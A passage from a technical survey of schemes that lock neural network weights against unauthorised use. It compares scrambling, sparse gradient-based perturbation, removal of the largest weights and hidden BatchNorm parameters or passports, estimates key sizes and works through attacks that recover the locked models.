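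S is a single number, no greater than the smaller of the layer's two channel counts. The paper's formula allows about 8.7 billion choices of S, when there are at most 512. But it undercounts when the owner locks more than one layer, because it includes the settings of only one, even if all 13 are locked. The next table gives corrected figures for several cases, still assuming one try a second.

| What the attacker has to find | Number of keys | Time |
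|---|---|---|
| τ for one fully scrambled 512 by 512 layer | 383 | 6 minutes |
| τ for two such layers together | 147,000 | 41 hours |
| τ for three such layers together | 56 million | 1.8 years |
| Which one of VGG-16's layers is locked, with its S and τ | at most 2.3 million | 27 days |
| S and τ for all 13 layers together | up to about 2²⁰¹ | out of reach |

An attacker with a single graphics card could realistically make one try a second. The card that Lin and colleagues used classifies about 200 images a second, and 200 labelled photographs are more than enough to distinguish 70% accuracy from 1%. Letting p and q vary would add at most 18 bits to the key for a 512 by 512 layer, which would help against this attacker but still leave the scheme far weaker than an ordinary cipher.

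### Searching one layer at a time

With many locked layers, the total number of possible keys can be very large, but this protects the model only if an attacker has to get all the layers right at once. The GoogLeNet results suggest that this isn't always necessary.

Suppose three layers are locked and the attacker has 1,000 labelled photographs. At 0.58% accuracy, the locked model gets about 6 of them right. Finding the correct setting for one layer should raise that to about 48 (4.76%), while a wrong setting that left accuracy at 0.58% would almost never get even 30 right by luck. Finding the second layer's setting would raise the number to about 383, and finding the third's would raise it to about 698. The attacker could therefore search one layer at a time, and the total number of tries would be the sum of the tries for each layer rather than their product.

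This reasoning assumes that each lock covering more layers includes all the layers in the smaller locks. The size of each rise would also depend on which layer the attacker unlocked first. Lin and colleagues didn't test such a search.

It would fail against a lock in which any one scrambled layer is enough to ruin the model. ResNet-18 scored 0.23% with two fully scrambled layers and 0.196% with one, so restoring one of two layers might produce no visible improvement. The attacker would then have to try pairs of settings, which takes 41 hours in the table above, or find some other clue.

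The regularity of the map might let the attacker treat each layer separately again. In the 4 by 4 example, the kernels that used to produce output channel 0 now lie along the diagonal from top left to bottom right, and those of the other channels lie along parallel diagonals. Higher values of τ also leave each channel's kernels in a regular pattern. If a trained network's channels differ in the typical size of their weights, the right τ would make each column of kernels look more uniform, and the attacker could test all 383 values without running the model. This is a conjecture. Lin and colleagues argue that weight statistics can't help an attacker because the lock leaves every value unchanged, but this holds only for the overall distribution, since the lock changes where large and small weights lie.

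An owner could easily have more keys. The 262,144 kernels of a 512 by 512 layer have about 2 to the power of 4.3 million possible orders, and an ordinary cipher could generate a random-looking order from a 128-bit key. This would rule out trying every key, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who can match the scrambled kernels to those of a public checkpoint.

### Finding a key bit by bit

An attack on a different lock shows that a search guided by accuracy can work in practice. Rajendran and colleagues designed the lock for a binary neural network, whose weights are all +1 or −1. The lock's key comes from a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose response depends on tiny manufacturing differences, so each chip produces its own key.

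The network recognises MNIST digits and has three layers of 512 neurons before its output layer. The lock divides the 512 columns of each weight matrix into 256 neighbouring pairs, with one key bit for each pair. If the bit is 1, the two columns swap, along with their gamma and beta. Each column belongs to one neuron, so the lock moves whole neurons without adjusting the next layer. Rajendran and colleagues reported that accuracy fell from 96.04% to 52.96%. With a separate 256-bit key for each layer, there would be 2⁷⁶⁸ possible keys.

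*Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (Basak, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that recovers most of the key without attacking the circuit that produces it. The attacker can read the locked weights and has 5,000 labelled images. The attack starts with a key of all zeros, tests both values of the first bit, and keeps whichever gives the higher accuracy. It then does the same for the other 255 bits, so one pass takes 512 tests.

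A single bit often has only a small effect, which may depend on other bits that are still wrong. Basak and colleagues therefore also tried blocks of four or eight bits, testing every combination within a block before moving to the next. This takes 1,024 tests for blocks of four and 8,192 for blocks of eight.

| Bits tested together | Key bits recovered | Accuracy after the attack | Average time |
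|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.14% | 93.47% | 7 minutes |
| 4 | 85.63% | 93.63% | 14.5 minutes |
| 8 | 86.99% | 93.92% | 59 minutes |

The unlocked network scored 96.45%, and the locked versions averaged between 54% and 58%, so the attacker recovered most of the lost accuracy even with about 35 of the 256 bits wrong. The wrong bits are presumably the ones that affect accuracy least, since the attack uses accuracy to set each bit.

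For convenience, Basak and colleagues used the same key for all three layers, so each correct bit repaired three layers at once. This probably made its effect easier to see. Three separate keys would total 768 bits, and the paper doesn't show how well the attack would work against them.

The practical gain for a thief is also smaller than it looks. A binary network that Basak and colleagues trained from scratch on the same 5,000 images reached only 59% accuracy, but ordinary classifiers can reach about 90% on MNIST with that many examples. The attack matters more for showing that a very long key gives little protection when each part of it has its own visible effect on accuracy.

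The same method would be less useful against a single τ. A value close to the right one gives a completely different order, so the attacker gets no hint of being close, but there are so few possible values that the attacker hardly needs one.

### Scrambling inside each kernel

*DNNCloak* (Che and Wang, 2022) rearranges the nine weights within each three-by-three kernel to defend against an attacker who records the traffic between a neural network chip and its external memory. Encrypting all the weights would hide them, but in the paper's simulations it increased the time spent on memory access by 59%. DNNCloak instead leaves the weights readable and encrypts only the information needed to put them back in order.

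For each kernel, the file holds nine bits that mark which weights are close enough to zero to leave out, followed by four bits for the original position of each remaining weight. If three of the nine weights are left out, the kernel takes 9 + 6×4 = 33 bits. Overall, the device has to encrypt about 10% as much data as before.

Leaving out 40% of the weights lowered VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than 0.1 percentage points. Across four networks, memory access with weights left out took 14% less time on average than with no protection, even with DNNCloak's other measures for hiding the network's structure in place. When no weights were left out, it took 26% more time than with no protection. Much of the gain therefore comes from storing fewer weights, which could also reduce the overhead of full encryption.

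The paper gives the chance of guessing the order of an m-by-m kernel as 1/m!, which would be one in six for a three-by-three kernel. This seems to be a mistake, because the kernel has nine weights and so 9! = 362,880 possible orders. If three of the weights are zero, they are interchangeable and 60,480 orders remain. An attacker could try that many for one kernel, but VGG-16 has about 1.6 million kernels. Restoring one would have no measurable effect on accuracy, so bit-by-bit searches like Basak and colleagues' would have little feedback to guide them.

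Che and Wang also report that, in a test with 5,000 images, their scheme resisted retraining as well as full encryption did. But it reveals much more than full encryption to someone who has a public checkpoint, because the checkpoint contains the same nine values, or nearly the same, in their proper order.

### Hyper-chaotic scrambling

*Active Protection Scheme of DNN Intellectual Property Rights* (Duan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines scrambling with small changes to the weights. The method first finds the layers that reduce accuracy most when disturbed, then chooses the largest weights in those layers. Unlike the cat map, it doesn't need a square region.

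The new order comes from a four-variable version of the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system in which tiny differences at the start grow quickly. Starting from four secret numbers, the owner computes four sequences and sorts each from smallest to largest. For example, sorting 0.7, 0.2, 0.5 gives 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, which moves the first number to the end. The owner rearranges the weights in the same way, then adds a small number to each chosen weight, as in AdvParams.

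The key contains the four starting numbers, the positions and added values, and the dimensions of the locked layers. In the main tests, Duan and colleagues locked 1% of the weights in 80% of the layers. Accuracy fell to about chance for seven classifiers on each of four image sets. With the key, accuracy was usually within 0.01% of the original. These tests combined scrambling with the added values, so they don't show how much of the damage came from scrambling.

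Duan and colleagues put the number of possible starting values at 10¹⁴, or about 2⁴⁷, which is fewer than the 2⁴⁹ keys that Lin and colleagues claimed for the cat map. Duan's group encrypts the starting values with AES-256, but this doesn't increase the number of possible values. An attacker who guessed the order would still need the added numbers, which may be the stronger part of the lock.

The published formula also limits how the weights can be reordered. Each sequence reorders one dimension: the input channels, the output channels, or the rows or columns within kernels. Weights that shared an input channel before the scramble still share one afterwards. An attacker could therefore look for the order of each dimension separately.

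Because chaos amplifies tiny differences, a device that rounds its calculations differently from the owner's computer could produce a different kernel order and fail to unlock the model.

### Watermarks that survive the scramble

An owner who wants both a lock and a watermark has to make sure the lock doesn't destroy the watermark. Many watermarks hidden in the weights depend on the order of the weights, so scrambling makes the watermark unreadable until someone unlocks the model.

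Li, Li and colleagues avoid this in *Encryption Resistant Deep Neural Network Watermarking* by combining kernels into "fused" ones that stay the same when the original kernels are reordered. A sum has this property because it doesn't depend on the order of the kernels. Fused kernels contain few numbers, so a small additional network expands them to fit a longer message. The owner trains this network together with the protected model and can later read the watermark from the scrambled file.

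A thief can calculate anything from a scrambled file that the owner can calculate without the key. The cat map preserves the sum of all the kernels in its square, which reveals very little about a layer with 262,144 kernels. DNNCloak preserves the sum of the weights in each kernel, which determines how the kernel responds to an area of uniform brightness. The thief therefore learns this response for each of the 1.6 million kernels in VGG-16, but not how they respond to edges and textures.

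## How few weights need to be hidden to disable a network?

Scrambling moves thousands or millions of weights. Other locks change only a few, in some networks fewer than fifty. A device can undo so few changes almost instantly, and the key may take up only a few kilobytes. But the rest of the model stays readable, so the lock's security depends on how hard it is to find the changed weights and work out their original values.

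### Why a few chosen weights matter so much

Random errors in a network's weights usually do little harm. In *NNSplitter*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2023) changed 275 of the 11.17 million weights in a ResNet-18 classifier for CIFAR-10. When they picked the weights at random, accuracy fell only from 93.07% to 91.35%, even though they tuned the new values to do as much damage as possible. When a search program picked the weights, accuracy fell to 10%, which is no better than guessing.

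Most schemes of this kind find the important weights with a quantity that training programs already calculate. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are. The gradient of a weight, written g, is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. If each weight changes by a small amount d, then

new loss ≈ old loss + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + g₃d₃ + …

Random weight changes mostly cancel out in this sum. Suppose a million weights have gradients of the same size g, and each weight moves by ε. If the directions are random, the loss typically changes by only 1,000 × gε, up or down (1,000 is the square root of a million). If every weight moves in the harmful direction, the loss rises by 1,000,000 × gε.

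An owner who can change only N weights, each by at most ε, should therefore take the N weights with the largest gradients, ignoring their signs, and change each one by

d = ε × sign(g)

For example, suppose four weights have gradients 0.1, −3, 0.2 and 2, with N = 2 and ε = 0.1. The rule lowers the second weight by 0.1 and raises the fourth by 0.1, which adds about 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 to the loss. Raising the other two weights by the same amount would add only 0.03.

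The formula is accurate only for small changes, and real locks make fairly large ones. It is therefore better at ranking weights than at predicting the damage.

### Twenty weights per layer

*Enabling Secure in-Memory Neural Network Computing by Sparse Fast Gradient Encryption* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2019) applied this rule to chips whose memory keeps the weights when the power is off. Anyone who gets hold of such a device can read them. Encrypting the whole memory after each use would be slow, and every write wears the memory cells.

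The owner adds up each weight's gradient over a set of labelled images, selects the N weights with the largest totals in each layer, and moves them by ε in the direction that reduces accuracy. This takes one pass through the images and changes no more than about 0.1% of the weights in any layer. Cai and colleagues estimate that disturbing different groups of weights and measuring the accuracy each time would take 399 days for VGG-16, even with 1,000 weights in each group.

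They tested the lock on ImageNet.

| Network | Most changes per layer | Step ε | Original accuracy | Accuracy without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20 | 0.2 | 69.75% | 0.704% |
| ResNet-50 | 30 | 0.1 | 76.13% | 0.438% |
| ResNet-101 | 20 | 0.1 | 77.38% | 0.144% |
| VGG-16 | 30 | 0.2 | 71.59% | 0.818% |

With the same number of changes per layer, accuracy fell fastest in the deepest network, probably because each layer passes its errors on to the next. VGG-16 was more resistant than ResNet-18, which has a similar number of layers but about a tenth as many weights.

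Because the step is the same everywhere, the key doesn't have to store original values. It needs only each changed weight's position and one bit for the direction. In a network with L layers, an entry for a layer with M weights takes

⌈log₂ L⌉ + ⌈log₂ M⌉ + 1 bits

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. ResNet-101 has about 101 layers, and its largest have 2,359,296 weights, so an entry takes at most 7 + 22 + 1 = 30 bits. Twenty entries for each of 101 layers come to 60,600 bits, or 7.6 kilobytes. Storing each original value as a 32-bit number instead of the direction bit would double this to 15.4 kilobytes. The network itself has about 44.5 million weights and takes up 178 megabytes.

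The device unlocks the model by reversing each step, which restores the original accuracy apart from any rounding. It unlocks each layer just before using it and locks it again afterwards. Only the first layer causes a delay, because the device can unlock the others while it is computing. With about ten changed weights in ResNet-101's first layer, Cai and colleagues estimate the delay at 1 to 4 microseconds, depending on the type of memory.

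The repeated writing wears out the memory cells, though. Some last for only about a million writes, and each prediction writes to every locked cell twice, so the weakest cells could fail after 500,000 predictions. Cai and colleagues suggest using the scheme in devices that run only occasionally, or spreading the writes over the whole memory.

If an attacker interrupts the device once, most of the model is still locked. But the attacker could copy each layer in turn while it is unlocked, as with layer-by-layer decryption.

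### Can an attacker spot the changed weights?

A large step does more damage but is easier to detect. When Cai and colleagues raised ε to 0.5 in ResNet-18, many of the changed weights fell outside the normal range of their layers. Anyone who knows ε can also recover the original values of these weights, because a weight above the range must have moved up and one below it must have moved down. At an ε of 0.1, the changed weights stayed within the range.

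An attacker can also repeat the owner's calculation on the locked network to find the weights that now have the largest gradients. Cai and colleagues checked the top 1,000 in each layer and found 9% to 14% of the changed weights in the three ResNets and 41% in VGG-16. They consider this safe because there are about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 weights from 1,000. But an attacker with labelled images could test corrections one at a time, as in the bit-by-bit search for a scrambling key. Most of the changed weights would still not be among the candidates.

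### Disguising the hidden weights

In *Probabilistic Selective Encryption of Convolutional Neural Networks for Hierarchical Services*, Tian, Zhou and Duan (2021) tried to make locked weights statistically indistinguishable from ordinary ones. To choose which weights to lock, they looked for those that do the most damage when removed together, whereas a gradient describes the effect of a slight change to one weight.

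The method gives each weight a probability of removal. A program repeatedly removes weights at random according to these probabilities, measures the network's performance on different images, and adjusts the probabilities to make performance as bad as possible. A penalty on the number of removed weights keeps the selection small. Removal is all or nothing, so it provides no gradient to follow, and the program uses a smooth approximation of it during the search. The owner then locks the weights with the highest probabilities in each layer.

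To disguise a weight, the owner adds a pseudorandom number generated from a secret key, rescales the layer's sums to between 0 and 1, and converts them into values from a bell curve with the layer's mean and standard deviation. For example, if the sums run from −3 to 5, a sum of 3 becomes (3 + 3)/8 = 0.75. If the layer has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, 75% of the bell curve lies below 0.0135, so the locked file stores 0.0135. The key holder reverses these steps to recover the weight.

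The published formula has a flaw. It rescales the smallest sum to exactly 0 and the largest to exactly 1, which correspond to minus and plus infinity on a bell curve. These infinite values would be obvious outliers, so a working version has to keep the rescaled sums strictly between 0 and 1.

Tian and colleagues also prove that the share of information about the added disturbance that an attacker can get from a layer's locked weights shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of hidden weights in the layer. For 100,000 hidden weights, 1/√n is about 0.003, but for 20 it is 0.22, so the theorem guarantees little for locks that change only a few dozen weights. It also covers only attackers who study the locked weights alone, without sample images or a public checkpoint. Subtracting the checkpoint from the locked file could expose a changed weight even if its value is ordinary for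 the layer, because fine-tuning usually moves weights much less than locking does.

The disguise requires many more changes because the new values are ordinary ones, not chosen to do damage. Tian and colleagues locked parts of four convolutional layers in a VGG-19 classifier for CIFAR-10. Hiding about 8% of those layers' weights, or roughly 121,000 in the standard version of the network, reduced accuracy from 91.24% to 10%. The best of the simpler selection rules they tried required hiding 40%. With the key, accuracy returned to 91.24%. The unlocking data took up less than 508 kilobytes.

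An attacker could also treat the locked weights as a noisy signal and smooth them, but the best of six smoothing methods tested raised accuracy to only 24.72%.

### Selling partial access

The owner can group the hidden weights by importance and give each group its own key. Customers who pay for the lowest level get the key to the most important group, and higher levels add more groups. Tian and colleagues tested five levels on the VGG-19 classifier and on DnCNN, a network that removes noise from pictures. They measured picture quality in decibels, where higher is better.

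| Level of access | Classifier accuracy | Quality of cleaned pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00% | 13.61 dB |
| 1 | 65.41% | 20.12 dB |
| 2 | 78.65% | 23.23 dB |
| 3 | 82.58% | 25.52 dB |
| 4 | 87.33% | 26.58 dB |
| 5 | 91.24% | 28.35 dB |

A company could offer rough noise removal for free and charge for better results. In one example, the fully locked network made a noisy picture worse.

Partial access also gives a thief a better starting point. Tian and colleagues judged attacks by whether they raised the fully locked classifier's accuracy to 65.41%, the accuracy of the lowest access level. A customer at that level already has this accuracy, knows the positions and original values of the most important hidden weights, and needs to repair only the rest.

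### One weight at a time

AdvParams, the 2021 lock that changes 47 weights in a CIFAR-10 classifier, also uses gradients to choose weights, but recalculates them after every change because each change alters how the network responds to the next. Xue and colleagues need only 300 labelled images to choose the weights. In each chosen layer, the program finds the weight with the largest gradient and moves it in the harmful direction by 7% of the layer's range. It then repeats the process and can pick the same weight several times.

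The program stops when the loss passes a threshold of 12 or 15. A network that rated ten classes equally likely would have a loss of 2.3. At a loss of 12, the locked network is confidently wrong, since this corresponds to giving the correct class a probability of about six in a million.

| Image set and network | Weights changed | Share of all weights | Original accuracy | Accuracy without the key | Drop in points |
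|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, DenseNet | 23 | 0.00698% | 91.01% | 10.36% | 80.65 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 47 | 0.00552% | 92.02% | 10.86% | 81.16 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs), AlexNet | 48 | 0.000205% | 94.85% | 6.94% | 87.91 |

The share for GTSRB is very low mostly because AlexNet has 23.4 million weights, since the number of changes is about the same as for CIFAR-10. Some layers are also more vulnerable than others. In AlexNet, changing the first layer alone reduced accuracy to 12.64%, but changing any other single layer had almost no effect.

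The key that restores the original accuracy is tiny. For AlexNet it has 48 entries, each using four bytes for a position and four for the amount added, which comes to 384 bytes.

To avoid creating outliers, the program stops weights at limits near the ends of their layer's range. In the CIFAR-10 network, each limit is 5% of the range from the nearest end. But weights that reach the same limit end up with the same value, and Xue and colleagues note that some changed weights are identical, especially in AlexNet. An attacker who knew the rule could calculate the limits from the layer's smallest and largest weights, then search for weights with exactly those values. This would reveal the weights' positions but not their original values, so the attacker would still have to estimate at most a few dozen numbers. The published tests don't include this search.

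They do include an attacker who restored accuracy to between 56% and 64% by rerunning the selection procedure. Cai and colleagues reported only how many changed weights a similar attack found, not how well the network worked after those weights were corrected. Finding a small share of the positions could still help an attacker if those positions matter most.

### One original value for every hidden weight

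NNSplitter makes the key smaller by choosing weights whose original values were nearly the same. The owner picks a constant c, the average of the layers' median weights, and allows changes only to weights very close to it. In the ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, c was −0.0012, and all the chosen weights had been between −0.00128 and −0.00112. The key therefore contains only the weights' positions and c, so for 300 weights it holds 301 numbers instead of 600.

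The search program picks one or more output channels in each layer, and a second program adjusts the eligible weights in those channels to raise the loss. The search program then receives a higher reward for lower accuracy, which it uses to improve its choices. When Zhou and colleagues picked the channels at random instead, they had to change 26% to 125% more weights to reduce accuracy to the level of guessing.

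Across nine combinations of network and image set, between 96 and 876 weight changes reduced accuracy to below 11% on image sets with ten classes and below 2% on those with a hundred. Putting c back in place of the changed weights lowered accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points compared with the original model.

Zhou and colleagues keep the key in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The ordinary processor runs each layer with the locked weights, and the TEE corrects the affected output channels. This needs little secure memory because a layer only adds up products, so each wrong weight causes an error equal to the input multiplied by the difference between the locked weight and c.

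The new values stay within 95% of the original range, so the simplest search for outliers won't find them. But the changes turn weights near zero into larger ones, so an attacker can try clipping, which replaces every weight beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself. Clipping restored some accuracy at first, then lowered it again as it began to alter weights that were originally large, and accuracy never reached 50%.

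The single value c is another weakness, because an attacker can estimate it from the locked file. A few hundred changes among millions of weights hardly affect the medians. Only the positions of the changed weights therefore remain secret. Instead of just clipping weights, an attacker could set suspicious ones to c and check whether the loss falls. Zhou and colleagues argue that their search is harder to retrace than a ranking by gradient, but they tested clipping and retraining, not an attacker who reruns the search.

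### Removing the largest weights

*CoreLocker* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) chooses weights without using any images or gradients. It takes the largest ones, because a large weight amplifies its input and usually has more influence on the result. In convolutional layers, it ranks channels by the sum of the absolute values of the weights that produce them, or by their gammas in the BatchNorm layer. The lock sets the top 5% to zero, and the key restores them exactly.

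Hiding the selected weights reduced accuracy to about chance for every classifier tested on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-164 dropped from 76.02% to about 1%, while removing a random 5% of its weights left it at 62.79%. The method also works on transformers, the type of network used in most language models. When the language model BERT was used to sort news articles into four categories, its accuracy fell from 87.2% to 25.3%.

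This simpler method needs a much larger key. For ResNet-101, 5% of the weights would be about 2.2 million values, or 8.9 megabytes, more than a thousand times the size of the gradient-based key. An attacker can see from the zeros which weights were removed, so the lock relies on the difficulty of reconstructing millions of values.

Removing fewer weights leaves the locked network more accurate, so an owner could offer it as a free demonstration version. ResNet-164 kept 73.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100 when the lock removed 0.05% of its weights, 51.9% at 0.5%, and 24.4% at 1%.

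In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, Wang and colleagues support the method with a mathematical limit on how much a network's outputs can vary. The limit depends on the spread of the weights in each layer, which shrinks when large weights are removed. They show that removing the largest 5% multiplies the limit by at most 0.95 per layer, which leaves at most 0.6% of it after 100 layers. However, removing a random 5% would reduce the limit by the same factor on average, and that does far less damage. The actual reduction is probably greater for the largest weights, since the top 5% of a bell curve account for about 28% of its variance. Even so, the experiments are better evidence than the theorem, because a classifier needs only the correct class to score highest, and its predictions can be right even when its outputs vary little.

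### The smallest key is not the safest

All these schemes try to reduce accuracy to chance with as few changes as possible. This keeps the key small but leaves the attacker less to reconstruct. *PrivDNN* (2026) describes the same conflict when encrypting selected neurons. Encrypting fewer neurons saves computation but can let an attacker recover more of the model's accuracy, so the owner has to test several settings and choose a compromise.

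*TT-SEAL* (2026) sets a stricter target for networks compressed by splitting each grid of weights into a chain of smaller ones. It encrypts the smallest set of pieces that keeps the accuracy of an attacker's reconstruction within three percentage points of the black-box baseline, which is the accuracy the attacker could reach if every weight were encrypted. The owner must therefore hide more weights than it takes to stop the network from working, enough that the readable ones barely help an attacker build a copy.

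### Updating a locked model

Companies often retrain a model after releasing it, for example to handle new data. With most locks, the owner has to unlock the model, train it, lock it again and send every customer the whole file and a new key. The owner can't avoid these steps by training the locked model directly, because the network learns to work without the key.

Wang and colleagues demonstrated this with a ResNet-152 classifier, which they locked for MNIST and then trained on other image sets. The table shows its accuracy without the key after that training, including results for AdaLoc, their proposed scheme.

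| Lock | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 87.19% | 91.80% | 87.01% |
| NNSplitter | 90.29% | 93.40% | 86.20% |
| CoreLocker | 81.71% | 80.07% | 76.26% |
| AdaLoc | 10.01% | 10.00% | 1.02% |

AdaLoc hides the largest 5% of weights, as CoreLocker does, but updates change only those weights. The locked file on the customer's device and the positions in the key therefore stay the same, and the owner sends only new values for those positions. ResNet-152 has about 60 million weights, so an update would be about 12 megabytes instead of 240. Half-precision numbers would reduce it to 6 megabytes, which would fit in the roughly 10 megabytes of secure memory that Wang and colleagues describe as typical for an application in a TEE.

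This works because training tends to change large weights most, so freezing the small ones usually reduces performance only slightly. With the key, the updated ResNet-152 reached 88.88% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 87.35% when all its weights could change. Training a random 5% of the weights gave only 28.57%. In other tests, freezing weights lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.27% to 91.26%, and DeBERTa, a language model, scored 66.20% instead of 74.50% at judging the sentiment of tweets.

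The table compares convenience more than security. The older locks failed because training could change every weight, and a thief who retrains an AdaLoc model can also change the other 95% of the weights. An old key still opens the version it was made for, since the locked file never changes, so a customer whose licence has expired can keep using the earlier model without updates.

Wang and colleagues tested AdaLoc only on classifiers, not on models that generate text or images. They also left out attackers who exploit the rule for choosing which weights to hide. Such an attacker would know that every hidden weight was among the largest in its layer, which narrows its possible values without revealing the exact one.

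## Can hiding the normalisation parameters be enough?

An owner can leave every convolution kernel readable and hide only the BatchNorm parameters. A network has few of these parameters, and each one affects a whole channel, so a very small key can control the whole model. But an attacker also has few numbers to find.

### Two numbers per channel

For a trained network, Ioffe and Szegedy write BatchNorm's one multiplication and one addition per value as follows:

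y = a × x + b

a = gamma / √(variance + ε)

b = beta − a × mean

In the earlier example (mean 10, standard deviation 2, gamma 3, beta 1), a is 1.5 and b is 1 − 15 = −14, so the input 14 again gives 7.

The preceding convolution can absorb both numbers. If the owner multiplies all the kernels that produce this channel by 1.5 and subtracts 14 from their summed output, the network gives the same results without a BatchNorm layer. Engineers call this folding, and software often does it to make a finished model run faster.

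A wrong gamma or beta can do a lot of damage. For example, if a channel's normalised value is 2 and beta is 1, changing gamma from 3 to −3 changes the output from 7 to −5. ReLU then turns the −5 into zero, so every kernel in the next layer that uses the channel gets the wrong input.

The key can be tiny. *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm* (Frankle, Schwab and Morcos, 2020) reports that the ImageNet version of ResNet-18 has about 9,600 gammas and betas among its 11.7 million parameters, or 0.08%. At four bytes each, they would make a key of about 38 kilobytes.

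Folding also shows the weakness of hiding these parameters. Even if the owner hides the mean, variance, gamma and beta, the attacker has to find only a and b for each channel. In a layer that turns 64 channels into 64, the attacker can read all 36,864 kernel weights and has to find only 128 unknown values.

### A PIN for face recognition

*Premium Access to Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bringer, Chabanne and Guiga, 2020) hides gammas in a face recognition network for phones. The network is based on ResNet-18 and has 14 million parameters. A user who enters the right PIN gets the "premium" mode, and anyone else gets a degraded mode that still works.

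The researchers wanted to hide as few numbers as possible, so they looked at how the parameters changed during training. By the last epoch (pass through the training data), most gammas had almost stopped changing, while most kernel weights were still changing. The paper doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that a gamma sets only a channel's overall strength, which may settle before the details of the channel's kernels do.

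Bringer and colleagues reasoned that an attacker could recover the settled gammas with a short training run, but that the moving ones accounted for the final gains in accuracy. They therefore hid the 62 moving gammas, which were in four BatchNorm layers, and replaced them with random numbers between 0 and 0.4. They also tried a looser definition that counted a gamma as moving if it had changed in either of the last two epochs, which gave 124 gammas in three layers.

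The table shows how often the network rejected the right person when its threshold let in one impostor in 10,000 or one in 100,000.

| Hidden numbers | Right person rejected (1 impostor in 10,000) | Right person rejected (1 impostor in 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| None (premium mode) | 0.24% | 0.70% |
| 62 moving gammas in four layers | 0.28% | 0.86% |
| 124 moving gammas in three layers | 0.34% | 0.99% |
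| All 128 gammas in one layer | 0.32% | 0.96% |
| 64 kernel weights in the first layer | 0.34% | 0.97% |

Bringer and colleagues decided that the extra damage from hiding 124 gammas didn't justify doubling the number of hidden values. They recommended hiding the 64 kernel weights instead, one for each output channel of the first layer.

The PIN works without ever producing an error message. The owner writes each hidden value as 8 bits and joins them into one large number, O. The phone stores another number, g, chosen so that

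g^PIN = O

The calculation uses a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which every power of a member is also a member. A small example uses the remainders after division by 23. Suppose the secret O is 13 and the PIN is 3. The phone stores 18, because 18³ leaves the remainder 13. A thief who tries the PIN 2 gets 2, and one who tries 4 gets 4. Both results look like ordinary values, so the thief has to run the network to find out whether they are right.

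The actual field has 2⁵²¹ elements, so one element can hold 65 values of 8 bits. The 62 gammas or 64 kernel weights fit, but 124 gammas would need a larger field.

With the gamma lock, random PINs raised the rate at which the right person was rejected from 0.24% to only 0.28% on average. This small difference makes the right PIN hard to recognise, especially as each test took about 15 minutes, but it also gives a thief little reason to look for it. With the lock on kernel weights, random PINs gave a higher average rejection rate of 0.87%.

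The scheme also assumes that the attacker has no suitable face images for retraining. But public collections of faces exist, including the one Bringer and colleagues used for their tests. The paper doesn't test an attacker who retrains the gammas.

### Gammas computed from a passport

Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, don't store gamma and beta at all. Their network computes them from its own kernels and a secret input called a passport, which has the same shape as the layer's normal input:

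gamma = average(W ∗ P₁)

beta = average(W ∗ P₂)

Here W stands for the layer's kernels, ∗ for convolution, and P₁ and P₂ for the two parts of the passport. The layer processes the passport as if it were an image, then averages each output channel to get one number.

Suppose an output channel reads two input channels through one-by-one kernels with weights 2 and −1. If the passport's two channels average 0.5 and 0.4, gamma is 2×0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6. A wrong passport with averages 0.1 and 0.9 gives −0.7, which has the wrong sign.

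The owner chooses the passport first and trains the kernels so that the resulting gammas and betas work. To make passports, Fan and colleagues ran 20 images through a trained network of the same design, recorded the values entering each layer, and picked one image's values at random for each passport layer. Three such layers give only 8,000 combinations, so the owner must keep the images secret too.

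Training also forces the signs of the gammas to encode a message, with eight channels per letter. The owner can later read this message as a watermark.

Fan and colleagues put passports in the last three convolutional layers of AlexNet and the last block of ResNet-18. With the right passport, ResNet-18 scored 94.62% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.85% for an ordinary version. With random passports, accuracy fell to about 10%. Computing the gammas and betas made predictions about 10% slower.

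Fan and colleagues also tested an attacker who had all the training data, kept the kernels fixed and tried to recover gamma and beta. The attacker's best accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84% for AlexNet and 70% for ResNet-18. They concluded that nobody could restore the original accuracy with a forged passport.

Hiding the normalisation parameters is probably not enough. The convolution and averaging in the formula are both linear, so an attacker who finds working gammas can often solve for a passport that produces them. In the example, passport averages of 0.3 and 0 also give 0.6. A thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need a passport, because the gammas and betas are the same for every picture. A paying customer can compute them once, save them in an ordinary BatchNorm layer, and pass on a model that no longer needs a passport.

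### A passport the customer never sees

Fan and colleagues also proposed training a network to work both with and without a passport, so the owner could keep the passport private and use it only to prove ownership. This worked badly with BatchNorm. *Passport-aware Normalization for Deep Model Protection* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) found that a ResNet-18 trained this way scored only 21.99% on CIFAR-10 without the passport. The values inside the network have different averages in the two modes, so BatchNorm's shared mean and variance suits neither mode.

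Zhang and colleagues gave each mode its own mean and variance. They put a small two-layer network between the passport and the gammas, which made training easier. Accuracy without the passport rose to 94.25%. It was 93.66% with the right passport and 9.83% with a random one. An attacker who adjusted the random passport step by step reached 41.23%.

But the owner removes the passport branch before delivering the model, so both the customer's copy and a thief's work without a key. The branch therefore serves as a watermark and does not prevent unauthorised use.

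### Replacing the passport layer

*Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2023) shows how to recover a passport-locked model without the passport. The attacker has the kernels and a small part of the training data. The missing gammas and betas show which layers use passports, so the attacker replaces those layers with normal BatchNorm layers. The attacker then sets every gamma to 1 and every beta to 0, and trains only these parameters.

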